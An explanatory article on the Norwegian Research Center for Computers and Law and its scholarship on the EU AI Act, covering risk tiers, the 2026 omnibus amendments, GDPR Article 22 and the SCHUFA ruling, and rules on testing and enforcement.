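# The Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law on the EU AI Act and Risk-Based Regulation

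## The research centre and the law it studies

The Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL, in Norwegian *Senter for rettsinformatikk*) is part of the law faculty at the University of Oslo. Its researchers study how law applies to information technology and how lawyers and public offices use that technology. Several of them have written about the AI Act since the European Commission proposed it in 2021 as a general law on artificial intelligence. Much of their work examines whether the law's requirements really increase with risk, as the EU says they do, and how it fits with older rules on personal data and product safety. They have also advised the Norwegian government, because Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law through the EEA Agreement.

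### The centre and its people

The Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL) is old for its field. On 16 March 1970, the university's Department of Private Law took the first step towards organised research on law and electronic data processing, according to *Kampen mot datakriminalitet og cyberkriminalitet i 50 år*, Schjølberg's (2026) memoir of fifty years' work on computer crime. Knut Selmer and Jon Bing began the work. The group became a section of the department in 1971 and has been the NRCCL since 1981, according to *Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law* by Schartum (2008), who chaired the centre at the time of writing.

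Mainframes and databases first drew the lawyers' interest. In *Forord*, a foreword to the centre's fifty-year history, Michalsen (2019) names data protection, the technology of law and the law of technology as subjects that have lasted from the start. Lovdata, the database in which Norwegian lawyers look up statutes and judgments, came out of the same circle. Bing published an article on "computer-friendly legislation" in 1977, and Schartum earned his doctorate in 1993 with a legal examination of the program code in the government's automated decision systems. The centre was therefore studying automated public decisions and personal data decades before the EU had an AI law.

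Tobias Mahler, a professor at the centre and its acting director in September 2025, is one of four people whose names recur in its work on the AI Act. He had a long-standing interest in risk before he came to the Act. His University of Oslo publication list shows work from 2004 onwards on adapting CORAS, a graphical method of risk analysis, to legal problems. A 2008 paper found no generally accepted definition of "legal risk", and his *Legal Risk Management* followed in 2010. He also helps write technical standards for AI.

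Lee Bygrave, also a professor there, has worked on technology regulation for three decades. His book *Data Protection Law* (2002) grew out of his Oslo doctorate. The University of Oxford's *Lee Bygrave* profile describes him as head of VIROS ("Vulnerability in the Robot Society"), the project behind Mahler's writing on robots. Samson Esayas, an associate professor at the centre, and Luca Tosoni wrote the commentary on Article 61 of the Act, which covers people's consent to take part in tests of AI systems, and Article 81, which covers disputes between national authorities.

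Tosoni has left the centre. According to *Luca Tosoni*, his profile at the law firm Schjødt, he took a doctorate in cybersecurity law at the University of Oslo in 2023, served at the Norwegian Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet), and then joined the firm. Part of his writing on the AI Act therefore postdates his time at the centre and is Oslo work only in a loose sense.

### The usual picture: four levels

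The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies and authorities in every member state without the need for national legislation. Its stated aims are a working single market for AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which lawyers call the digital omnibus, made the first substantial changes to the Act in July 2026.

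Officials usually present the Act as a pyramid of four levels. Irina Orssich, who heads the Commission's sector for AI policy, gives a version of this pyramid in Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025).

Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier, including social scoring, manipulation that gets around a person's free will, and certain uses of biometric data. The omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these new bans if such output is the system's purpose, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

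High-risk systems are the tier below banned practices, and an AI system can fall into it in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated by the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if those laws require an outside body to check the product. Medical devices are the standard example. Article 6(2) covers AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, migration control and the courts. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it finds that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory tasks, but the provider must document that assessment and register the system.

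Annex I has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft, and the EU instead has to write matching requirements into each sector's own rules.

Article 50 sets transparency duties for a third group. People should know that they are talking to a chatbot, providers of generative systems must mark synthetic content so that others can detect it, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Everything else falls in the lowest group, for which Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Orssich places the vast majority of AI systems here and writes that they come "without additional legal obligations under the AI Act", though Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of AI systems at every level. Since the omnibus, they need only take measures to support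 their staff's knowledge, without guaranteeing a particular result.

Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the pyramid. These models can serve many tasks, and other companies build them into their own systems. All providers of these models have some transparency obligations, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and manage the risks that these pose. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on a large language model bought from another company, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system, while the model's developer answers to the Commission under Chapter V.

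The four risk levels are a way of presenting the Act, which never sets them out as a single scale. Mahler argues in the same volume that they make a patchwork of legislative strategies look like one method.

### What the high-risk rules demand

Before a company can sell a program for sorting job applications, it must run a risk management process (Article 9) in which it identifies what could go wrong, takes measures, and judges whether the residual risk, what remains after those measures, is acceptable. It must check the quality of its training and test data and look for bias (Article 10), write technical documentation (Article 11), and build the program to log events automatically (Article 12). It must also give the buyer usable instructions (Article 13). A person must be able to oversee the program effectively (Article 14), and the program's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must be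 adequate (Article 15). The company also needs a quality management system that covers all of this (Article 17).

The company then has to show that it has complied, through a conformity assessment (Article 43). For a recruitment program, it does this itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside body, so for most of that list no independent body checks the system before it reaches the market. Technical standards are important for showing compliance. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such standards, the provider has to work out for itself what terms like "adequate" robustness mean.

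The provider's duties continue after the sale. It must monitor how the system performs in use (Article 72), report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that can order a system corrected or withdrawn (Article 73), and correct a system that does not comply. The employer who buys the program is a deployer and has fewer duties. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27), and may now reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, becomes a provider and takes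 on a provider's duties (Article 25).

### The timetable after the omnibus

Almost none of the duties in the previous three paragraphs bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to wait. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to that proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. As of December 2026 the timetable is this:

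| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, AI literacy, the original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models (Chapter V) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50) and most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of synthetic content by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
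| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The amending regulation applies this exemption by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterwards. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting the requirements, unless its provider intended it for public authorities. For software that its maker updates every month, much will depend on what counts as a significant change.

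The omnibus also changed the Act's substance, though sometimes less than the Commission had wanted. The Commission proposed removing companies' AI literacy duty and ending registration for systems that escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The final text weakens the literacy duty and simplifies registration. Other changes narrow the high-risk class. For example, a component that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws in Section A already protect people as well as the Act does, so that providers can skip the duplicate duty. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, becomes the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model.

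The most awkward change for the Oslo work is the omnibus's move of machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act's requirements will therefore reach industrial robots through the EU's Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must amend with changes that take effect by 2 August 2028. Mahler's *Navigating the Machinery Regulation* analysed how a robot maker would comply with both laws side by side, which was the arrangement at the time.

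The Commission expected its proposal to save between 297 and 433 million euros in administrative costs. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing.

### Three kinds of legal work

The Oslo writing on the Act can be divided by method into conceptual analysis, interpretation and advice to lawmakers. Mahler's chapter on the "risk-based approach" analyses a phrase the EU uses to describe the Act and examines whether the Act's parts fit it. The commentary by Tosoni and Esayas interprets particular provisions, as does Mahler's work on robots. Both try to establish what the provisions require and how they fit with neighbouring laws. In the University of Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), a response to the government's consultation on a Norwegian AI act, six legal scholars, including Mahler and Esayas, told the ministry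 where they thought its draft fell short.

All of this work is legal analysis, which can show that two provisions conflict, that a definition leaves out a case, or that a draft statute gives patients fewer rights than a treaty requires. It does not measure the Act's effects, such as whether recruitment programs discriminate less or what compliance costs a small firm. Nobody can measure the effects of complying with the high-risk rules until those rules apply.

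## Conceptual analysis: is the AI Act really based on risk?

Tobias Mahler has asked this question twice, first in a paper on the Commission's proposal, written in September 2021, five months after the proposal, and then in a 2025 chapter on the final Act. His answer changed little. The Act deals with risk in many places and in several ways, but its well-known sorting of AI systems into levels serves mainly to keep the law's burdens proportionate.

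### A problem of scope

In *Between risk management and proportionality*, Mahler (2022) counted 344 occurrences of the word "risk" in the proposal. Many of its rules were risk-based in some sense, but the drafters applied the phrase "clearly defined risk-based approach" only to the use of risk levels as thresholds for legal requirements.

Sorting AI systems into risk levels resembles the work of a safety engineer, who identifies hazards, ranks them and treats the worst. Mahler saw signs that the Commission had been less rigorous, and he argued that the levels really solved a problem with the law's scope. The proposal defined AI as software that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions using any of a list of techniques, which ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistical methods. Under this definition, a single set of duties would have applied to both a shop's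 sales forecast and a program that assesses asylum applications. The levels let the Commission keep the definition without imposing those duties on most of the software it covered. Mahler calls this purpose legislative proportionality, after the principle that EU law should not impose more than its aims require.

The final Act supports him. Recital 26, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the approach by the need for "proportionate and effective" rules. The definition of AI also stayed wide. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reads it as covering almost all software, because it sets no minimum level of autonomy and doesn't require a system to adapt after deployment.

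Mahler claims only that the levels do not *primarily* manage risk. They still affect risk, because they determine which providers must run a risk management process, and a ban removes a risk outright. Recital 26 is good evidence of why lawmakers adopted the levels, but it does not show that the levels have little effect on risk.

### Risk regulation and risk-based regulation

In the 2025 chapter *Risk Narrative*, Mahler restates the point with a distinction from regulatory theory. Risk regulation aims to control or reduce a risk, while risk-based regulation varies in strictness with how risky the lawmaker thinks the activity is. The Act as a whole is risk regulation, and its classification of systems is risk-based. Older writing used "risk-based" more narrowly, for agencies that focus their inspections on the worst cases. Mahler prefers to call that risk-based enforcement, and the Act leaves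 the authorities some room for it.

Many laws could be called risk-based, as he shows by inventing a pyramid for road vehicles. Heavy military tanks would pose an "unacceptable risk" and be illegal for civilians. Cars would be "high-risk" and require registration and safety checks. Electric scooters would be "limited risk", with a few rules on matters like parking, and bicycles would be "minimal risk". Traffic law already makes roughly these distinctions without using these labels. The GDPR likewise protects certain sensitive kinds of personal data more strictly without calling them high-risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation lists machines that need closer checks but doesn't use the term, apparently to avoid stigmatising them.

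Part of Mahler's explanation for why the EU built the Act around risk, even though the label is optional, is that the concept connects two bodies of law that have little in common. Product safety law tries to prevent physical harm and relies on engineering. Article 3(2) of the Act borrows its definition of risk from this field, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer can apply that formula to a surgical robot, at least roughly, by using failure rates and injury records. Fundamental rights law protects dignity, autonomy and equal treatment, and lawyers decide its cases by argument and by balancing interests. They do not usually estimate the probability and severity of discrimination. By using the phrase "risk to fundamental rights", lawmakers could address both concerns in one statute and enforce it through the existing product safety system.

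The EU could have followed the approach of the Council of Europe's AI Convention, which turns ethical principles into binding legal ones instead of starting from product law. Mahler regards the EU's connection between product safety and fundamental rights as useful, and it explains how a law modelled on the rules for lifts and toys came to cover bias in recruitment. But the definition of risk in Article 3(2) was made only for product safety. Ebers, drawing on work by Karen Yeung and Mahler's colleague Lee Bygrave, objects that one cannot simply rank violations of fundamental rights on a scale from trivial to serious.

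### The pyramid and the legal text

The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had only two classes, "high risk" and everything else. The German government's Data Ethics Commission proposed a pyramid with no new rules at the bottom, duties that grew with the level of risk, and prohibitions at the top. Mahler thinks this may have influenced the EU's version.

Mahler also traces the pyramid to the risk matrix, a grid that risk managers use to plot probability against severity, with low risks in green, medium in yellow and high in red. When tilted, the grid looks much like the pyramid. This resemblance helps officials present the law as systematic and modern, and Mahler compares the pyramid to a graphical user interface for a text that few people will read. The resemblance also suggests that someone has plotted AI systems on such a grid.

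The Act's operative text contains much less of this structure. Mahler finds only two explicit distinctions based on risk, one between high-risk systems and all others, and one between general-purpose models with and without systemic risk.

| Level in the pyramid | What the Act's operative text contains |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A list of banned practices in Article 5, without this label |
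| High risk | A defined legal category (Article 6) |
| Limited risk | Transparency duties in Article 50, without this label |
| Minimal risk | No such category; voluntary codes for all systems that are not high-risk |
| General-purpose models (sometimes a grey layer underneath) | A separate chapter, with its own category of systemic risk |

The AI Act's risk levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can be a high-risk system and also have to disclose that it is a machine.

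Below high risk, the category with legal meaning is "not high-risk", which the pyramid obscures by splitting it in two. Bygrave and Rebecca Schmidt devoted a 2024 paper to these systems and the role of soft law, meaning non-binding rules, in governing them. Bygrave had already raised the problem of incentives in a talk. The University of Oslo's announcement, *Regulation of "low-risk" AI systems under the forthcoming AI Act* (2024), added the words "a case of no sticks, no carrots?" Under the voluntary codes in Article 95, providers would apply some or all of the high-risk requirements, but a provider that ignores the codes breaks no rule. Recital 165 suggests that the codes may lead to wider use of trustworthy AI, but a firm would share that benefit with competitors that had done nothing. Some firms may still join to protect their reputation or because customers ask. But if a harmful kind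 of system is missing from the high-risk list, a voluntary code is a weak substitute for listing it.

The Commission's impact assessment considered scenarios, but Mahler found no risk tables and no estimates of probability or severity behind the high-risk uses in Annex III. He considers Article 7's criteria for adding new uses sensible, but not a method that an outsider could check. He concludes that the classification came from political negotiation and value judgements, which he considers legitimate.

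Lilian Edwards was harsher about the proposal. In *Expert opinion* (2022), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, she called its risk-based nature "illusory and arbitrary" and described its lists as political compromises. She pointed to a Council draft from November 2021 that added insurance and digital infrastructure with little or no justification but left out emotion recognition, which many regard as unscientific. If nobody knows why the present uses are on the list, it is hard to argue from the criteria in Article 7 that another use belongs there.

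The Commission replied that a fixed list creates certainty, since a provider can look up its product instead of assessing its risk level. Edwards conceded that providers might game a test based on criteria, or be too optimistic about their own systems. But the final Act gives up some of the certainty of a fixed list through the exemption in Article 6(3), and her worry about self-assessment applies there.

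General-purpose models fit the pyramid worst, because it sorts systems mainly by intended purpose and these models have no single purpose. Chapter V instead classifies them by their properties. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that place it in the systemic-risk category. Mahler concludes that the Act regulates two separate objects, systems and models, with a different risk regime for each. The concept of risk also changes, because the Act describes systemic risk by its impact on the EU market or on society as a whole, which is hard to express as probability combined with severity. Ebers adds that smaller models can be just as risky and that lobbying by France and Germany shaped the threshold. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns the uncertainty about these models into a flexible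 legal category rather than resolving it.

### One recruitment program, three judgements of risk

Mahler's most useful observation for practice is that a given system has no single level of risk under the Act. He describes this problem in general terms, and the following example is invented.

A company develops a program that ranks job applicants. Annex III lists recruitment, so under Article 6 the program is high-risk before anyone has examined how well it works. The exemption for systems without significant risk does not apply because the program profiles people.

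The company then has to manage the program's risks under Article 9. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of the proposal, Schuett (2023) describes this article as a backup. The rules on data, human oversight and accuracy should already have removed much of the risk, and Article 9 makes the provider deal with what remains. If the company finds that the program ranks people with career breaks too low, it might retrain the program and instruct employers to have a person read every rejected application. It can then judge the remaining risk acceptable and sell the program, which the Act still classifies as "high-risk".

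A year later an employer uses the program on applicants with foreign qualifications, and many good candidates end up at the bottom of the ranking. Under Article 79, the market surveillance authority can investigate whether the program "presents a risk". If it does, the authority can demand measures under Article 82, even though the company has met every requirement. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which applies to AI systems as products, adds a fourth term, "serious risk", which does not clearly match any category in the Act. Mahler calls the result a "risk-regulatory cacophony".

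The three judgements do not contradict each other, because lawmakers assessed a type of use in advance, the provider assessed one product after improving it, and the authority assessed what the product did to real applicants. Mahler slightly overstates his point when he writes that Article 79 has no defined threshold. The article uses a vague threshold from the 2019 regulation, under which a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose.

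The main difficulty is that a provider and an authority can interpret "acceptable" differently, for example when deciding how many qualified applicants a program may wrongly reject. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, feared that uncertainty about how far to reduce risks would tempt firms to fudge the limit without a principled justification. A standard can describe how to test for bias, but someone still has to decide how much bias is acceptable.

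The example also shows that a common description of the Act is incomplete. Mahler reports that Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn contrasted the Act's top-down model, in which the lawmaker assigns the risk levels, with the GDPR's bottom-up model, in which organisations assess the risks of their own data processing. The top-down description fits Annex III, but it leaves out the assessments of particular systems that providers make under Articles 6(3) and 9 and authorities make under Article 79.

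Mahler suggests replacing "high-risk" with a neutral name. Lawmakers could have written "regulated AI systems" or "Category A systems", much as the Machinery Regulation lists dangerous machines without a risk label. Readers would then not mistake membership of the category for a finding about a particular product, or assume that everything in it is equally dangerous. The change would be easy to make, but it would still be unclear why a use belongs in the category and when a provider can stop reducing risk. Parliament and Council kept "high-risk" when they amended the Act in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

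Nobody knows how much harm the old term does. Mahler leaves open whether the language of risk makes the Act easier or harder to understand, and answering that would require studying firms and authorities at work, not just reading the text. Employers might avoid a sound product because its label alarms them, or providers might neglect residual risks because they think the classification has already dealt with them. It is equally possible that compliance staff quickly learn the three meanings and that the confusion does little harm. Whether job applicants get worse protection cannot be known until the high-risk duties apply.

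### Repair the risk-based approach, or give it up?

Ebers agrees with Mahler that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based, but he considers this a flaw the EU can fix. He argues that a proper risk-based law weighs benefits against harms and bases its categories on evidence. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation lets a manufacturer justify a risk by a greater benefit. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows this, for instance when an opaque diagnostic model is more accurate than a transparent one. Ebers also finds the categories both too broad and too narrow. A tool that only detects duplicate records can fall under Annex III, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. Health software that does not count as a medical device may escape the high-risk rules even if it endangers patients.

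The Act already provides for most of the remedies Ebers proposes. The Commission can issue guidelines, amend Annex III and adjust the conditions for exemption, while standards can adapt the requirements to different kinds of system. Ebers admits that guidelines can only interpret the law, and that some conflicts between the Act and related laws need new legislation. The 2026 amendments support both his hope and his caveat. They tie the classification more closely to actual danger by narrowing the concept of a safety component, but Parliament and the Council had to legislate to make that change.

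Mahler and Ebers disagree about the value of the "risk-based" label. Ebers treats "truly risk-based" as a standard that the Act ought to meet. Mahler sees the risk framing as an optional addition to choices that lawmakers would have had to make anyway, so the missing calculations discredit the label more than the rules. Mahler's view is stronger where fundamental rights are at stake. Ebers himself argues that violations of rights do not come in measurable degrees, so it is hard to see how better evidence could let lawmakers calculate whether recruitment, for example, belongs on the list. Evidence about how often recruitment programs discriminate would still inform that political decision, though it could not replace it.

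Other scholars accept the Act's description of itself as risk-based. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* takes this view and looks to harmonised standards and further guidance to keep the Act's safeguards proportionate.

The American law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) objects to the choice of risk regulation itself. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, she argues that this kind of law brings "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed. It tends to aim at fixing a technology on the assumption that people will use it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it at all. It deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify, can disguise policy decisions as technical ones, and usually gives injured people no compensation. Neither neutral labels nor better evidence would solve these problems. Article 5 partly addresses the assumption of use by banning some uses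 altogether, but the bans are narrow.

Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, apply the criticism to the final law, objecting that it relies on a quantified definition of risk although human rights violations typically cannot be quantified. Mahler's findings suggest that lawmakers put this definition into Article 3 but did not use it to draw up Annex III. If so, the mismatch mainly affects providers, who have to apply the definition when they manage risks to rights under Article 9.

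Kaminski and Selbst's other objection, that the Act gives individuals few rights, is harder to answer. There are exceptions, such as a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But in the recruitment example, the rejected applicants can alert the authority, while the Act gives them no right to sue the provider. Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge that the EU could choose a product safety model partly because other laws, such as the GDPR, already give people rights and remedies. How well the Act protects rejected applicants therefore depends heavily on how it works with those laws.

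## Interpretation of provisions: data protection, testing, enforcement and robots

Article 22(1) of the GDPR may protect rejected job applicants where the AI Act does not. It gives people a "right not to be subject to" decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. Researchers with ties to Oslo have done much work on interpreting this provision, and have also interpreted parts of the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Court rulings and legislation have since made some of their conclusions outdated.

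### A ban or a right to object

*The right to object to automated individual decisions* (Tosoni, 2021) examines whether Article 22(1) bans such decisions in general or gives people a right that they have to invoke. An example of such a decision is when a bank's program scores loan applicants and rejects everyone below a certain score, without an employee looking at the applications.

If Article 22(1) is a ban, the bank can automate the decision only under an exception in Article 22(2), which requires that the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Without an exception, the first automated rejection breaks the law, and the authorities can fine the bank even if no applicant complains. If Article 22(1) is a right to object, the bank can reject applicants automatically, and it breaks the law only if one of them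 objects and it doesn't have an employee decide that application.

Under both readings, an applicant cannot insist on avoiding the program where an exception applies. If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The dispute is therefore mainly about applicants who stay silent. The GDPR requires the bank to tell applicants about the program, but some will not read the notice or realise that they can object.

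Tosoni interpreted Article 22(1) GDPR by its wording, context, place in the legal system and purpose, which are standard methods in EU law. He concluded that it gives people a right that they can choose whether to exercise. In *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) reached the same conclusion and drew on several of his arguments. The paragraph uses the word "right", as did the corresponding article of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) applies only where an exception rules out an objection, so it does not duplicate a right to object. The GDPR also obliges companies to inform people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)", which would be an odd duty if that paragraph banned them. Those who read it as a ban can reply that the duty concerns decisions that an exception permits,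 but then the drafters should have referred to Article 22(2), which contains the exceptions.

The best argument for a ban is that a right to object would make the consent exception unnecessary, since a person who is happy with an automated decision could just not object. Thouvenin and colleagues call this argument powerful. Supporters of a ban also want the law to match the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, which explicitly prohibits similar decisions. But the directive also shows that EU lawmakers could write an explicit prohibition when they wanted one.

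Most scholars read the provision as a ban, as did the EU's data protection authorities in joint guidelines. One Austrian and two Dutch courts agreed without explaining why. The Oslo scholars were divided. Lee Bygrave, writing with Isak Mendoza in 2017, supported reading it as a ban, but Thouvenin and colleagues list his later work as undecided. They count Dag Wiese Schartum among those who saw a right. Countries had already implemented the corresponding article of the 1995 directive differently. Germany and Finland, for instance, made it a ban, the United Kingdom made it a right to object, and Italy combined the two.

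Thouvenin and colleagues blame the drafting, which they think leaves room for almost any argument. Tosoni's method could give the bank a definite answer, but with a text this open, it could not rule out the opposite answer.

### What the Court of Justice decided

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the reading of the provision as only a right to object. The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

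The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose protection. The rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank, which might have to explain it, would generally lack the information.

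In reaching this result, the CJEU described Article 22(1) as a "prohibition in principle" that people do not need to invoke individually. This is the opposite of Tosoni's reading. The Court gave the point one paragraph, citing its Advocate General, and did not discuss the arguments from the word "right" or the duty to inform. It would be risky for a lawyer to dismiss the paragraph as an aside, even though the German court had not asked about the point directly, because the CJEU went on to apply it by treating scoring of this kind as prohibited unless an exception applies and the necessary safeguards are in place.

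In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate omnibus on data protection, which the EU is still negotiating. The proposal would replace the "right" with a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are lawful, and add that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticised this as a move away from the general ban. The change would make the contract exception easier to use, but it would not restore Tosoni's reading. A bank that made a solely automated decision outside the listed cases would break the law whether or not anyone objected.

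The proposal met resistance among the member states. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the whole omnibus. Negotiations with Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission has reopened debate over the wording of Article 22, but SCHUFA remains the authoritative reading unless the negotiations change the text.

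### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Many programs only advise a person, who then decides. Davis and Schwemer (2023) argued in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, six months before the SCHUFA judgment, that Article 22 can also cover some of these programs. Sebastian Schwemer is affiliated with both the University of Copenhagen and the NRCCL.

Davis and Schwemer use the example of LEGALESE, a tool that retrieves similar earlier cases for an official making a decision, such as whether to grant someone a welfare benefit. On the usual view, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if the official has real discretion and does more than rubber-stamp the output. Davis and Schwemer object that this view considers only the last step. A process can contain several decisions, and a score or ranking may itself be a fully automated decision even if a human makes the final choice.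 The GDPR's preamble supports them by stating that a decision "may include a measure". They also argue that a narrower reading would let organisations avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process.

One objection to applying Article 22 to an automated step that precedes a human decision is that it makes the word "solely" pointless. Davis and Schwemer reply that the human decision still falls outside the article, which covers only the automated step, and only if that step has legal or similarly significant effects of its own. They think this avoids the question of whether human involvement was "meaningful". Courts would probably still face that question, because to find out how much a score affected a benefit claimant, they would have to look at how often and how freely officials departed from it.

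In SCHUFA, the Court confirmed their broad reading for credit scores, but the ruling does not settle the case of LEGALESE. The Court was worried about a gap in protection when three parties are involved, whereas a welfare office that runs its own tool can be asked to explain it. A search tool that finds old cases may also have too little influence on the result for the ruling to apply.

SCHUFA applies more easily to a recruitment program. If an employer buys rankings from an outside firm and almost never interviews people near the bottom, the ranking probably counts as a decision about those people. The program could meet the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act and still need an exception under the GDPR.

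### Testing AI systems on people

Tosoni and Esayas interpreted two articles of the AI Act. One of them, Article 61, applies to tests under Article 60, which allows providers to try out high-risk systems on people before putting them on the market. These tests take place outside regulatory sandboxes, the supervised testing schemes that authorities set up. A provider needs a test plan and the approval of the market surveillance authority. A test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once.

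Under Article 61 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, participants must give informed consent before the test begins. The provider must explain the test's purpose, expected duration and any inconvenience. It must also tell participants that they can refuse or leave at any time, without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage, and how they can ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. The consent must be dated and documented, and the participant must get a copy.

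These conditions can be hard to meet. If a company tests its recruitment program on real applicants, some may agree because they fear that refusing will cost them the job, and such consent is hardly free. The Act's preamble also makes clear that consent to the test differs from consent to the processing of personal data, so the company needs a separate legal basis under the GDPR, whether consent or something else. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterwards.

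Article 60 originally covered real-world tests only for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. The omnibus, the EU's amending regulation, extends it to AI in products under Annex I. For products in Section B of that annex, member states can decide whether to allow real-world tests, and those that do must adopt a framework with detailed requirements and notify the Commission. A company that wants to try out a new robot among hospital patients will therefore depend partly on whether its own country allows such tests.

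### Who enforces the Act

Article 81, the subject of Esayas and Tosoni's other commentary, sets out what happens when one country's measure affects the whole EU market. For example, if the Spanish authority orders a recruitment program off the market and the problem extends beyond Spain, the authority must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act on it too.

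If another country's authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaches EU law, the Commission consults the Spanish authority and the company. It must decide within six months of the original notification whether the measure is justified. If it is, every member state has to restrict the program; otherwise, Spain has to withdraw its order. When the case concerns a banned practice, the deadlines are much shorter, at 30 days for objections and 60 for the decision.

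Tosoni covers enforcement more widely in a chapter on Articles 74 to 84 and 88 to 94 for González Fuster, Mantelero and Zanfir-Fortuna's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Tosoni managed several cross-border enforcement cases at the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, according to Schjødt.

The earlier group of articles concerns AI systems, which national market surveillance authorities mostly supervise. These authorities can demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, a high-risk system's source code. They can also investigate risky systems under Article 79 and use Article 80 to challenge a provider that has relied on the exemption in Article 6(3). The latter power is an important check on self-assessment, though it depends on authorities having the time and expertise to use it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation under Article 77,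 but since the omnibus they have to request it through the market surveillance authority.

Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models. It can request information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to systemic risks.

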